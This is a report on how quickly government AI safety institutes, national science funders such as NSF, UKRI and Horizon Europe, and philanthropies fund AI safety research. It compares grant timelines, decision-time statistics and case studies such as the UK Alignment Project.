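# How quickly public and academic institutions can fund urgent AI safety research

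## Timing a grant from the first idea to the first experiment

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend without behaving harmfully along the way), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it produces its outputs) and security (protecting systems against theft and misuse). AI companies do some of this work, and much of the rest depends on grants, which funders give for specific projects. It takes months to win a grant and more months before the money pays for salaries and experiments. AI developers may release several new models in that time.

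Four kinds of institution fund or host the work. Government AI safety institutes test advanced AI systems and study their risks, and some also give grants. For example, the UK AI Security Institute opened *The Alignment Project*, a £15 million fund, in July 2025. National science funders spend public research budgets across all of science. One of them, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), made decisions on 28,866 applications in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) does a similar job, as does the European Commission for the European Union, through its Horizon Europe programme.

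Universities mostly host research that others fund. They employ the researchers, sign the contract with the funder and keep part of the grant as indirect costs, or overhead, to pay for buildings and administration. Philanthropies give away private money and are freer to set their own rules. Different kinds of funder sometimes pool their money. The Alignment Project, for example, combines the institute's money with contributions from UKRI, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and companies including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

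### The stages of a grant

A grant usually begins with a wait, because most large public funders invite applications through a call for proposals, a public notice with a stated subject and deadline. A researcher who sees in March that an important test is missing may have to wait for a call that opens in November. The funder's staff choose the date, within budgets that need approval from above, and calls can be delayed or cancelled. The *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) allows the European Commission to cancel a call without compensating applicants. Advance notice helps because researchers can start writing early. In *Our strategy and delivery plan*, UKRI promises a quarterly list of future opportunities. Funders that take rolling applications, which they accept at any time and decide on as they arrive, remove the wait for a call.

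The researchers then write most of the application, and at a university an administrative office typically checks the budget and approves the submission. For its interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, the European Commission asked applicants how long this took. The median consortium coordinator reported spending 36 to 45 person-days on one proposal, and the typical partner 16 to 25. The coordinator's effort grew by about ten person-days for every 15 additional partners, so an urgent project has a reason to limit the number of partners. Some funders first ask for an expression of interest, a short application they use to choose who may submit a full one. This saves the applicants rejected at that stage from writing a full application, but adds a round for the eventual winners.

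Next, the funder's staff and outside experts assess the proposal. At NSF, staff check that it meets the formal rules. A programme officer, who is a scientist or engineer on the staff, then usually sends it to outside researchers in the field for peer review. According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), panels alone reviewed about 69% of proposals, with 3.8 reviewers per proposal on average. The reviewers only advise. According to NSF's *Merit Review Process*, the programme officer recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. NSF staff may also consider factors beyond the reviews, such as whether a risky idea could transform its field.

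Many things can delay a grant at this stage. Large or complicated proposals take longer. Reviewers can be hard to find, and *Washington Update* (2026), published by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that NSF has particular trouble finding them for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies. AI safety fits both descriptions. Government shutdowns can also close the funding office. After the 43-day US shutdown of 2025, NSF (2025) told its staff that it faced cancelled panels and a significant backlog, with fewer people to clear it.

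After a favourable decision, the funder and the host institution must sign a grant agreement before any money is released. This contract sets the start date, budget, required reports and payment schedule. For Horizon Europe, the Commission must also confirm that each beneficiary legally exists, verify its financial capacity where the rules require it and check that no ground for exclusion applies. The Commission's invitation to prepare an agreement does not commit it to fund the project. The University of Cambridge's *Preparing and setting up an EC grant* gives a timeline of up to five months from the deadline to the result, then three months to sign. Work normally starts after signature, and the Commission allows an earlier start only in exceptional cases. A team that begins during those three months usually has to use money from another source.

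The host can now recruit, which means advertising, interviewing and waiting while the chosen person serves a notice period or obtains a visa. By comparison, NSF took an average of 123 days to hire its own staff in fiscal year 2025. Experiments on large models also need time on specialised chips, which a university may have a queue for or not offer at all. If a grant does not budget for computing, the researchers it pays for may be unable to run their experiments. The Alignment Project provides computing from Amazon Web Services alongside the money, so its grantees can avoid a separate application.

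### Three clocks

Funders time different stretches of this sequence, and the word "fast" means little until one knows which.

Time to decision, which NSF reports, runs from the submission of a complete application to notice of the outcome. Because the count starts only once the application is complete, a funder that sends one back for a missing document can restart the count when the document arrives.

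Time to grant runs from the application deadline to a signed grant agreement. Horizon Europe has a legal target of eight months, or 245 days, for most of its grants.

Time to research is the period from when somebody sees a need for the work to when funded people start on it. This is the period that matters for urgent research, and the hardest to find published figures for. The first months pass before the funder has heard of the project. The last months are spent inside the host institution, and the figures that NSF, UKRI and the Commission publish all end earlier, at the decision or the signature.

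A funder can be fast by one measure and slow by another. A foundation may approve a project in a week and then spend two months agreeing terms with a university's lawyers. For Horizon Europe's two-stage calls, the Commission counts its eight-month target from the deadline for full proposals, which leaves out the first round of applications. IGLO (2026), a network of research liaison offices in Brussels, puts the overall time to grant for these calls at 17 months, which the 2026–2027 programme is to cut to 14.

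### Averages and late cases

Even on a single clock, the choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. Take three invented funds, each of which decides ten applications.

| Invented fund | Decision times | Mean | Median | Decided within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all ten in 5 months | 5.0 months | 5 months | 100% |
| B | seven in 1 month, three in 15 months | 5.2 months | 1 month | 70% |
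| C | all ten in 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 0% |

B's median decision time is one-fifth of A's, but their means are nearly equal because B's three very late decisions offset its seven quick ones. C decides nothing within six months, but every applicant gets an answer about two weeks after that limit, a far smaller harm than B's late decisions do to those three applicants. An applicant with savings and a second plan might prefer B, while A is the better choice for anyone who has to make a job offer by a fixed date.

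NSF's record has the same pattern. According to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, its mean time to decision stayed below six months in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, while between 30% and 35% of proposals took longer than 182 days. In 2025 the mean rose by less than three weeks, to 6.49 months, and the share decided within 182 days fell from 66% to 55%. From 2026 NSF judges itself by the mean, with a target of six months, citing accountability. The change has some merit, because a percentage counts a proposal one day late the same as one a year late. But NSF would have met the new target in all four earlier years, including the three in which it missed the old one.

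Refusals can also distort the figures. A funder that turns away weak applications in the first week lowers its mean and median decision times, even if successful applicants wait as long as before. UKRI is testing rejection by its own staff before outside review, as one of eight measures to speed up assessment. This may well free reviewers for the remaining proposals, and timing awards separately from refusals would show whether it does. Pending applications have the opposite effect. They count towards decision times only once they are decided, so a funder that clears an old backlog looks slower in the year it improves.

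### Adding up the delay

For a project that succeeds at the first attempt, the time to research is a sum:

total delay = wait for call + preparation + decision + agreement + hiring

Hiring here includes obtaining computing power. Where the two run side by side, only the longer one counts.

If calls for proposals open at regular intervals and a need is equally likely to arise at any time, the wait for the next call ranges from zero to a full interval and averages half of one. For a yearly call, the average is six months. When calls are irregular, the average wait is longer than their average spacing suggests, because a need is more likely to arise during a long gap. If gaps alternate between 6 and 18 months, calls still come once a year on average, but three quarters of needs arise in the long gaps, where the average wait is nine months. The rest arise in the short gaps, where it is three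 months, so the overall average is 7.5 months. If the funder never repeats the call, the wait has no limit.

The table below puts invented but plausible numbers, in months, into the sum.

| Stage (invented example) | Yearly call | Rolling fund |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for call | 6 | 0 |
| Preparation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Decision | 6 | 1 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hiring | 4 | 4 |
| Total delay | 19 | 5.75 |

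The yearly funder could truthfully advertise a decision time of six months, although its typical project starts 19 months after somebody saw the need. Halving the decision time would cut the total to 16 months. Opening the call twice a year would also save three months without requiring reviewers to read faster, though the staff would have to run two rounds.

Hiring makes up about 70% of the rolling fund's delay, compared with about 20% for the yearly call. If the fund's staff cut the decision from a month to a day, the project would still take nearly five months to start. It would start in under two months if the host already employed someone who could begin at once. Once decisions are fast, a funder saves the most time by considering who will do the work and whether they are free.

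Real projects can take less or more time than the sum of the stages. Some stages can overlap, since a researcher can write the proposal while waiting for a call, and a university willing to take the risk can advertise a post before the agreement is signed. Rejection adds time. An applicant who is rejected by the yearly funder and succeeds at the next call starts after 31 months instead of 19, while a second attempt at the rolling fund adds about five weeks. Researchers often apply more than once. NSF reports that they submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they receive, and that in 2020 only 36% of new lead researchers who won a first award did so on their first attempt.

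### Checking a claim to be fast

Four questions settle most of what an applicant or a donor needs to know about an advertised speed.

- Which clock is it? Ask for the event that starts the count and the event that ends it. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 timetable allowed three to five weeks from full application to answer, but 14 to 16 weeks from the opening of the call.
- Is the number a target or a record? Coe and Salmon, in *UKRI's new strategy*, report that UKRI aims for median decision times of 90 days on calls where applicants choose the subject and 60 days on targeted calls. The medians for 2025–26 were 194.5 and 127 days.
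- Which applicants does it cover? Time to grant describes only the winners, and in Horizon Europe those are about 14% of eligible proposals, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026).
- How many cases were late, and by how much? Horizon Europe's mean time to grant of 240 days, as of January 2025, was inside the 245-day target, yet 23% of grants missed it. An applicant with a fixed start date should ask how long the slowest tenth waited.

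## Running a grant call from a government AI safety institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set up the Alignment Project to fund work by outside researchers. At the launch, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that this research was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI development, as Greenberg reported for the technology news site Digit. The institute published a date for nearly every step of the call, and some grantees later published dates of their own, so outsiders can compare much of the plan with the outcome.

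### The timetable

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants six weeks, from the launch on 30 July 2025 to 10 September, to send an expression of interest. The institute planned to name a shortlist on 17 September. Full applications from shortlisted teams were due by 15 October, with decisions due between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. Winners would have two weeks to sign the funding agreement and would normally start within two weeks of signing. If the institute sent out agreements on the day it decided, the last projects would normally start by 17 December, 20 weeks after the launch.

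The institute planned to take about 21 to 35 days from the full application, which was quick by the standards of science funders. NSF, which counts from the same point, has recently averaged more than six months.

The AI Security Institute seems to have made a firmer commitment to the November dates as it revised its documents. In an earlier version of the guidance, it said it would "aim to notify" applicants within three to five weeks, and in the later version that it "will notify" them. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a post urging start-up founders to apply, gave a looser schedule, saying the institute was looking to distribute the £15 million within six months, or by the end of January 2026.

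### What happened

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, about three in five.

In the meantime, six new backers joined and the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million. That averages £450,000 per project, and at that size the original £15 million would have paid for only 33. The late money may have let the institute fund more than two dozen projects that it would otherwise have had to turn down.

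The government announced the awards in a press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), which is dated Friday 20 February but went online the day before. Ministers announced them as the AI Impact Summit in India was closing. At least one grantee, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, had already published news of its grant on 10 February.

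None of these notices gives the day applicants heard. The team in Tübingen may have heard in November, on schedule, or shortly before it published. It waited at most 153 days from the first deadline, or 118 days from the deadline for full applications. For the other projects, the public announcement makes both limits ten days longer, assuming the institute told the winners before the press. So the institute may have told the winners on schedule and published the results three months later, or it may have told them up to three months late. The timing matters to the winners because a team that hears in November can spend the winter recruiting.

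The winners waited at most 128 days between the full application and the announcement, almost exactly UKRI's median for targeted calls. The wait was up to 163 days if counted from the expression of interest, five weeks longer than that median.

There is less evidence on when work began. In March 2026, University College London was still looking for a research fellow for a project on the theory of deep learning led by the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe. The advertisement, which Lin circulated on a mailing list (*Research Fellow*), had a closing date of 26 March, nearly eight months after the fund opened. Saxe's existing staff and the project's partners at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden could have started without the new fellow, and the institute had told applicants that it would accept a March 2026 start if a team needed one. The vacancy shows only that this post was unfilled, but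 such a post is a large part of what the grant funds.

| Event | Date | Days after first deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist (planned) | 17 September 2025 | 7 |
| Full applications due (planned) | 15 October 2025 | 35 |
| Decisions (planned) | 5–19 November 2025 | 56–70 |
| ELLIS Institute publishes news of its grant | 10 February 2026 | 153 |
| Government announces 60 projects | 20 February 2026 | 163 |
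| University College London closes applications for its research post | 26 March 2026 | 197 |

If the decisions were late, one likely cause is the number of applications. The AI Security Institute had allowed a week to sift the expressions of interest, and its reviewers would have had to review more than 110 a day to finish on time. It had no earlier round from which to predict demand, as it told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

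New money may also have kept some decisions open. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, for "already-vetted" projects in the round then under way. OpenAI's money pays for the post at University College London. The expert reviews were over when OpenAI announced the grant, and projects like this one may have been waiting only for funding. The institute's announcement of the awards gives no explanation.

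### What each design choice cost in time

An expression of interest was about 1,200 words long, with up to 500 on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget. Applicants could send it before their university had approved the project. About 700 teams dropped out at this stage without having to write a full proposal or a detailed budget.

The extra stage was scheduled to take five weeks, one for the sift and four for the full applications, but it probably saved more time than it took. The AI Security Institute allowed three to five weeks to assess the full proposals, and it received 101. At the same pace, the same reviewers would have needed 24 to 40 weeks to assess 800. The institute also saved time by not giving unsuccessful applicants individual feedback. It invited them to revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, but they had little guidance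 on what to change.

During the four weeks for full applications, each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. Sponsors commented on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the application before the team submitted it. This helped newcomers most, and the institute had encouraged them to apply. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. An expert from another discipline may have a good idea but make elementary mistakes in presenting it to alignment researchers. If a sponsor can correct those mistakes in four weeks, the applicant avoids a rejection and a wait of perhaps a year for another call.

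The burden on the institute was greater. Its sponsors had to review the expressions of interest and then help improve 101 proposals, which took time from their other work. Because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal may want it to win, the institute kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full applications and had to find other reviewers.

In a small field, it is hard to find reviewers with no connection to the applicants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the grants. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, which adds another task to the schedule.

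Public money also brings checks on who receives it. The institute verified each applicant's legal registration and financial health, and used Spotlight, a government tool for screening grant applicants. It began these checks at the first stage so that an ineligible host could drop out before a sponsor had spent weeks on its proposal, but this meant staff had to start checks on hundreds of institutions that would never receive a grant. Applications came from 42 countries, and the winning ones came from eight of these.

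Foreign institutions have no British charity or company number, so the institute encouraged them to supply a DUNS number, an international business identifier, to make the checks smoother. Under UK subsidy law, a business that had received more than £315,000 in minor subsidies over three financial years might also be ineligible.

The institute saved time by declining, in most cases, to negotiate the funding agreement. A host had two weeks to sign, whereas Cambridge allows three months for a Horizon Europe agreement. Fixed terms are most useful if a university's lawyers can read them before the decision. This was difficult at first because, as *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* notes, the application page had placeholder text where the link to the agreement should have been.

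A university might object to some of the terms, but it can usually only accept them or give up the grant. The grantee keeps its intellectual property but must give the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it. The agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, so researchers who expect to change jobs within two years may want to raise this with the funder before applying.

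The coalition behind the fund grew to 16 backers, according to the AI Security Institute's list. They include four companies, venture capital investors, philanthropies and public bodies such as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder of ambitious research. Applicants could reach all of them with one application. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). OpenAI could add its money late in the round because the institute had already reviewed the applications.

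Each of the fund's backers could score applications by its own criteria, but the institute set aside no extra time for this, so all the scoring had to fit into the same three to five weeks. The backers also offered different terms. Businesses could receive an investment in return for shares, while universities and non-profits received grants. The institute recommended project lengths of four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The shorter recommendation was evidently flexible, because the team in Tübingen received two years of support from DSIT, enough for five full-time researchers.

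### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. In mid-March its *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. But by 13 August the institute said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to run further academic grant programmes and referred readers to its grants page for news.

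The institute gave no reason on the website. A general shortage of money would not fit well with the government's spending plan of October 2026, which expanded the institute's funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). But that plan came two months after the notice, and the institute can spend a larger budget on its own staff and tests rather than on grants. The institute may also have lacked staff time, though this is a guess. The first round left it with 60 projects to follow, and it had told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsors. A second round would have needed many of the same people to read several hundred new proposals.

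At the end of May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page was of little use to someone looking for a successor scheme. It listed two older schemes, the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants, and still carried an invitation to a webinar held on 12 June 2025. Applicants could not safely conclude that the Challenge Fund was still taking applications, and would have had to ask the institute.

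The loss of the second round delayed applicants more than any step in the first. If the second call had opened on 1 July 2026 and kept to the first call's intervals, a team that missed the 10 September 2025 deadline by a day would have had a decision between 7 and 21 October 2026. Instead, by the August notice, it had waited 11 months and had no new date. Teams that hoped to reapply after the institute rejected them at the first stage, where it turned down about 700, were in a similar position. Until a promised call opens, teams that depend on it should also apply for funding elsewhere.

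### The institute's smaller grants

The institute opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, nearly five months before the Alignment Project. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on questions such as how to stop attackers from bypassing a model's safeguards. The stated timeline was two to four weeks to consider an expression of interest, typically two weeks to complete the full application with a sponsor, and up to four weeks to decide, or about eight to ten weeks in total.

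The institute also planned 56 to 70 days for the Alignment Project, but those days ran from a common deadline, while the Challenge Fund's ran from each applicant's submission. A team that was ready on the opening day could have hoped for an answer from the Challenge Fund in eight to ten weeks, but would have had to wait 14 to 16 weeks for one from the Alignment Project, because the institute gave no priority to early applications.

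The Challenge Fund's timetable remains a target. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports over a hundred applications in the fund's first three months, but neither the update nor the grants page states how many awards were made or how long they took. After applicants asked for the fund to be clearer, faster and more accessible, the institute published a new list of research priorities and guidance on eligible costs, and replaced the single payment at the end of the project with monthly payments. Better guidance on costs may reduce the time that applicants and sponsors spend correcting budgets, but none of the changes shortened the stated steps.

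The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024. The grants offered up to £200,000 per project for work on protecting society's institutions and infrastructure from the effects of AI. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, organised the peer review and the awards, while the institute made the final choice of projects.

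*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, gave mid-December 2024 as the deadline for the first results, about seven months after the summit. Teams that passed the sift then had until 9 January 2025, a period that included Christmas, to provide a detailed budget before an expert panel met. The institute expected many applications and reserved the right to choose some of the shortlist by lot (partial randomisation). The lead applicant had to work in the UK, but up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. The institute had dropped the requirement for a UK-based lead by the time of the Alignment Project, which gave it a wider choice of researchers but many more foreign organisations to check.

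The scheme led to 20 projects. The institute had planned a second phase of larger grants to build on the first, but its grants page did not mention one at the end of May 2026. The Challenge Fund covered some of the same topics, including failures of AI in finance, healthcare and energy, so the institute may have moved the work there. Even so, researchers who had planned their exploratory projects around a later, larger grant would have had to compete again under different rules.

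| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1 million |
| Who organised the review | UKRI | The institute | The institute, with scoring by co-funders |
| Planned time to a decision | First results by mid-December 2024, then an expert panel | 8–10 weeks from the applicant's submission | 8–10 weeks from the first deadline |
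| Published result | 20 projects | Over 100 applications in three months | 60 projects from over 800 applications |

### Institutes in other countries

The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes both back the Alignment Project, so both help pay for outside research. Australia's institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, joined after the launch, and the British announcement does not give the size of its contribution. The coalition does not include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European Union's AI Office or the institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their absence is weak evidence that they do not fund outside research, because government bodies can also do so through contracts, tenders or another agency's grants.

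Canada's institute funds researchers through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit that runs the institute's research programme. In August 2025 Davidson reported that the institute would contribute up to 1 million Canadian dollars to the Alignment Project for work in Canada. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, four Canadian projects won grants of 165,000 dollars each, a total of 660,000 dollars for the first year. One winner, the statistician Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, is working on how to estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal.

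CIFAR's programme now supports sixteen projects, four in the Alignment Project and twelve in its own schemes, Catalyst Projects and Solution Networks. By joining the British fund, the Canadian institute gave its researchers a way to get funding and computing without organising a separate competition, but it tied them to the British timetable.

CIFAR advertised the call on 5 August 2025 and announced the Canadian winners six and a half months later, on 19 February 2026. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where two of the winners are fellows, confirmed that the grants last for one year, with the possibility of a second. For a project that ends after its first year, the time from advertisement to announcement was more than half as long as the research.

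## Getting a decision from a national science funder

The UK AI Security Institute designed the Alignment Project for a single subject and set its own timetable. A national science funder uses much the same procedure for AI safety as for chemistry or geology, so a safety proposal usually takes about as long as any other. NSF reports its average decision time every year and has run a call on AI safety, so its record is the easiest to examine.

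### A proposal's route through NSF

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a solicitation (invitation to apply) for AI safety research, describes the usual route. A university submits the proposal for its researchers. The programme officer can return it without review if, for example, it lacks a required section. Otherwise the officer recruits outside reviewers, usually three to ten at the time of that solicitation. Some send in written opinions individually, while others meet as a panel to discuss the proposals.

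If the division director approves the officer's recommendation, the proposal goes to the award office, the Division of Grants and Agreements, which checks the budget, the finances and compliance with policy. Only that office can commit money. A team that hires someone before the office signs does so at its own risk.

NSF aims to decide on a proposal within six months, but that excludes the time needed to write the proposal and issue the award. The six months start at the deadline or when the proposal arrives, whichever is later, and end when the division director acts on the recommendation. A flowchart in NSF's proposal guide allots about 90 days to writing the proposal, six months to review and 30 days to the award office, or about ten months in all. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the last stage may take longer for a new organisation, because NSF may check that the organisation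 has enough money to run the project and that its accounting system can handle federal funds.

The performance reports do not break down the six months by stage, but NSF described several slow steps in its December 2025 memo to staff. Officers could spend a long time looking for a third outside reviewer. Some divisions made applicants respond to the reviews before an award, or negotiated budget cuts with every winner to fund more projects. Panels also had to write long summaries of their discussions.

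### Five years of averages

NSF gives these figures for its recent fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Mean months to decision | Decided within 182 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.83 | 65% |
| 2022 | 5.80 | 66% |
| 2023 | 5.60 | 70% |
| 2024 | 5.87 | 66% |
| 2025 | 6.49 | 55% |
| Target for 2026 and 2027 | 6.00 | none |

The 2025 shutdown cannot explain the slowdown in fiscal year 2025 because it began on 1 October, the day after that fiscal year ended. Staff losses are a more likely cause. In February 2026 NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because people had taken an offer to resign, according to *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026). The administration also cancelled many existing grants, which may have taken up staff time.

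The mean covers every NSF programme, from workshops that staff can approve on their own to large research centres. If a fifth of proposals took two months and the rest took seven, the mean would meet the six-month target even though four in five applicants waited a month longer. An AI safety team would learn more from the decision times of the programme it is applying to, and could ask the programme officer for them.

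NSF's average decision time could also fall if it decides more small conference and workshop proposals in weeks, even while research teams wait as long as before. Since December 2025, conference and workshop proposals of up to $200,000 have not needed outside review. The limit for conferences used to be $100,000.

### The changes since December 2025

Since 8 December 2025, NSF has required at least two reviews for a full proposal, down from three. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) allows NSF staff to write one of the two, but only in rare cases where an officer cannot get two outside reviews.

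The lower minimum may save less time than it seems to. Suppose each review arrives at a random moment in the 12 weeks after the request. On average, an officer who asks three people and waits for all of them waits nine weeks, and one who asks two and waits for both waits eight. An officer who asks three and goes ahead when two have replied waits an average of six weeks. But the third review may then go unused, and NSF is encouraging its officers to ask for as few reviews as the rule allows.

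The change to panels could matter more, since most proposals go to a panel. An officer may now recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it, and NSF strongly encourages officers to turn down low-scoring proposals without a discussion too. FASEB reports that panels in NSF's biology directorate now discuss the proposals with variable scores. If other directorates do the same, clear cases will get quicker answers, but disputed proposals will still wait for a meeting. AI safety proposals could easily be among the disputed ones, because the field is young and researchers disagree about which methods are promising.

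The published figures do not yet show whether decisions have become faster. The period covered by the latest average ended two months before the new rules began. The next average will reflect both the rules and the shutdown, which added 1.4 months to the wait for every proposal pending throughout it. The goals have also changed. In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told its governing body, the National Science Board, that the agency aimed to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months. NSF did not reach that share in any of the five years in the table.

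By mid-September 2026, NSF had made 6,200 grants in the fiscal year, down from 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that, according to Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*. Wen (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*, says the number fell mainly because NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget in a central account that its core programmes could not use, so slow review is not the main reason. NSF also began paying most multi-year grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new ones in the year it makes the change.

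Budget problems can delay even a proposal that the reviewers liked. NSF staff had to submit new awards for the year by 3 August 2026, so a recommendation that missed that date would probably have waited until the new fiscal year began on 1 October. On 19 August the award office had about 400 grants queued. At the rate NSF made awards over the next four weeks, clearing them would take a little over three weeks, so the award office does not seem to be the main bottleneck.

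The host university may also affect how quickly a grant comes through. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported that NSF grants to certain universities had slowed, for unclear reasons. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, the time from application to award has also grown over the past two years, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (AAMC, 2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges.

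In September 2026 NSF was still announcing measures to speed up its decisions. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) promised trials of distributed review, in which applicants to a call assess each other's proposals. This gives the funder as many reviewers as applicants, all working to the same deadline, but the reviewers are also competitors. Stone also promised more short grants with rapid decisions, building on NSF's RAPID and EAGER schemes.

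### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's call on AI safety, now closed, followed a year of negotiation, according to the Alignment Forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. NSF ran the call with Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the related foundation Good Ventures. The programme was to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years.

| Step | Date | Days after the call opened |
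|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 27 February 2023 | 0 |
| First deadline | 26 May 2023 | 88 |
| NSF announces the first 11 projects | 31 October 2023 | 246 |
| Second deadline | 16 January 2024 | 323 |

NSF (2023) announced the first projects 158 days, or just over five months, after the deadline. It may have told the winners earlier, because the money came from the budget for a fiscal year that had ended a month before the announcement. The review was on time by NSF's standards. But if the negotiation took a full year, about 20 months passed between the start of the negotiation and the announcement, and the review took only a quarter of that time.

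Teams that narrowly missed the first deadline had to wait 235 days for the second. A team rejected in the first round had 77 days to revise its proposal before that second deadline, if it heard on the day of the announcement.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. NSF ran the process and chose the winners. The two philanthropies could observe the review and read the anonymised opinions, but they had no vote. This arrangement helps a donor because NSF finds the reviewers and handles the contracts. It can also attract established university researchers who would not think of applying to a small foundation. However, the grant did not bring a faster procedure, so a donor who funds research this way has to accept NSF's timeline.

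The field also changed while the funders were preparing the call. If the negotiation took a year, it began about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out two weeks after the call opened. The call was broad enough to include such systems, but NSF describes only two of the 11 winning projects as work on generative AI. One, at Harvard, was to develop mathematical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. Many of the others dealt with robots, vehicles or power grids. The call excluded research on protecting AI systems against adversaries, which is now one of the US government's stated priorities. A specific call can therefore go out of date before the grants begin, and a broad one may attract much work that its backers did not have in mind.

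### AI Forge

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a new programme on interpretability, robustness against attack and AI control (keeping AI systems under effective human authority). DARPA, the US military's research agency, would lead it, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) published a report on the research agenda of the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026, 11 months after the plan. As with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, it took about a year to get from the idea to something researchers could respond to.

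According to NSF's *AI Forge*, a forum of government, industry and universities will choose and manage the projects, and a non-profit will administer the forum. A university joins the forum, then submits an abstract of up to five pages. The forum's governing council invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day and selects the winners. The non-profit, Riverside Research, then negotiates the contracts. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that each project lasts 12 months, with a budget of up to $1.5 million in the first cycle.

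Several of these rules, including the short abstract, should make funding faster. New calls should come about every six months, so the average wait for one would be three months, and the organisers plan to revise the research questions just as often. The forum has 129 universities and each may submit only one abstract per cycle, so the council would have to sift at most 129, far fewer than the Alignment Project's 800.

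Because of the limit, researchers must first compete within their university for its endorsement. If a university submits several ideas, the organisers assess only the first valid one they receive. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Independent AI safety organisations cannot lead a project, but they may be able to join one as a partner if Riverside Research and the government approve.

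According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first cycle had closed to applicants by late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, but the platform listed no active projects. Selection may well be quick, but the programme has not yet completed a cycle to judge it by.

NSF's general programmes are open to AI safety researchers too. On 17 August 2026, NSF released 12 broad calls worth more than $1.5 billion across the sciences and engineering. A team applying to a broad call doesn't have to wait for one on its exact subject, but it does have to persuade reviewers who may know little about AI safety.

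### Horizon Europe and UKRI

The European Commission has a legal time limit, while NSF has only a goal. Horizon Europe takes an average of 7.9 months to reach a signed grant agreement. An average NSF grant takes about 7.5 months to reach the same point, if NSF's award office takes the 30 days that the flowchart allots to it. NSF's own average looks much faster than Horizon Europe's because it leaves out the award office's time.

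| Funder and count | Latest figure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, to decision, all proposals | Mean 6.5 months | 6 months |
| Horizon Europe, to signed grant, winners only | Mean 7.9 months | 8 months |
| UKRI, to decision, applicant chooses the subject | Median 6.4 months | 3 months |
| UKRI, to decision, targeted calls | Median 4.2 months | 2 months |

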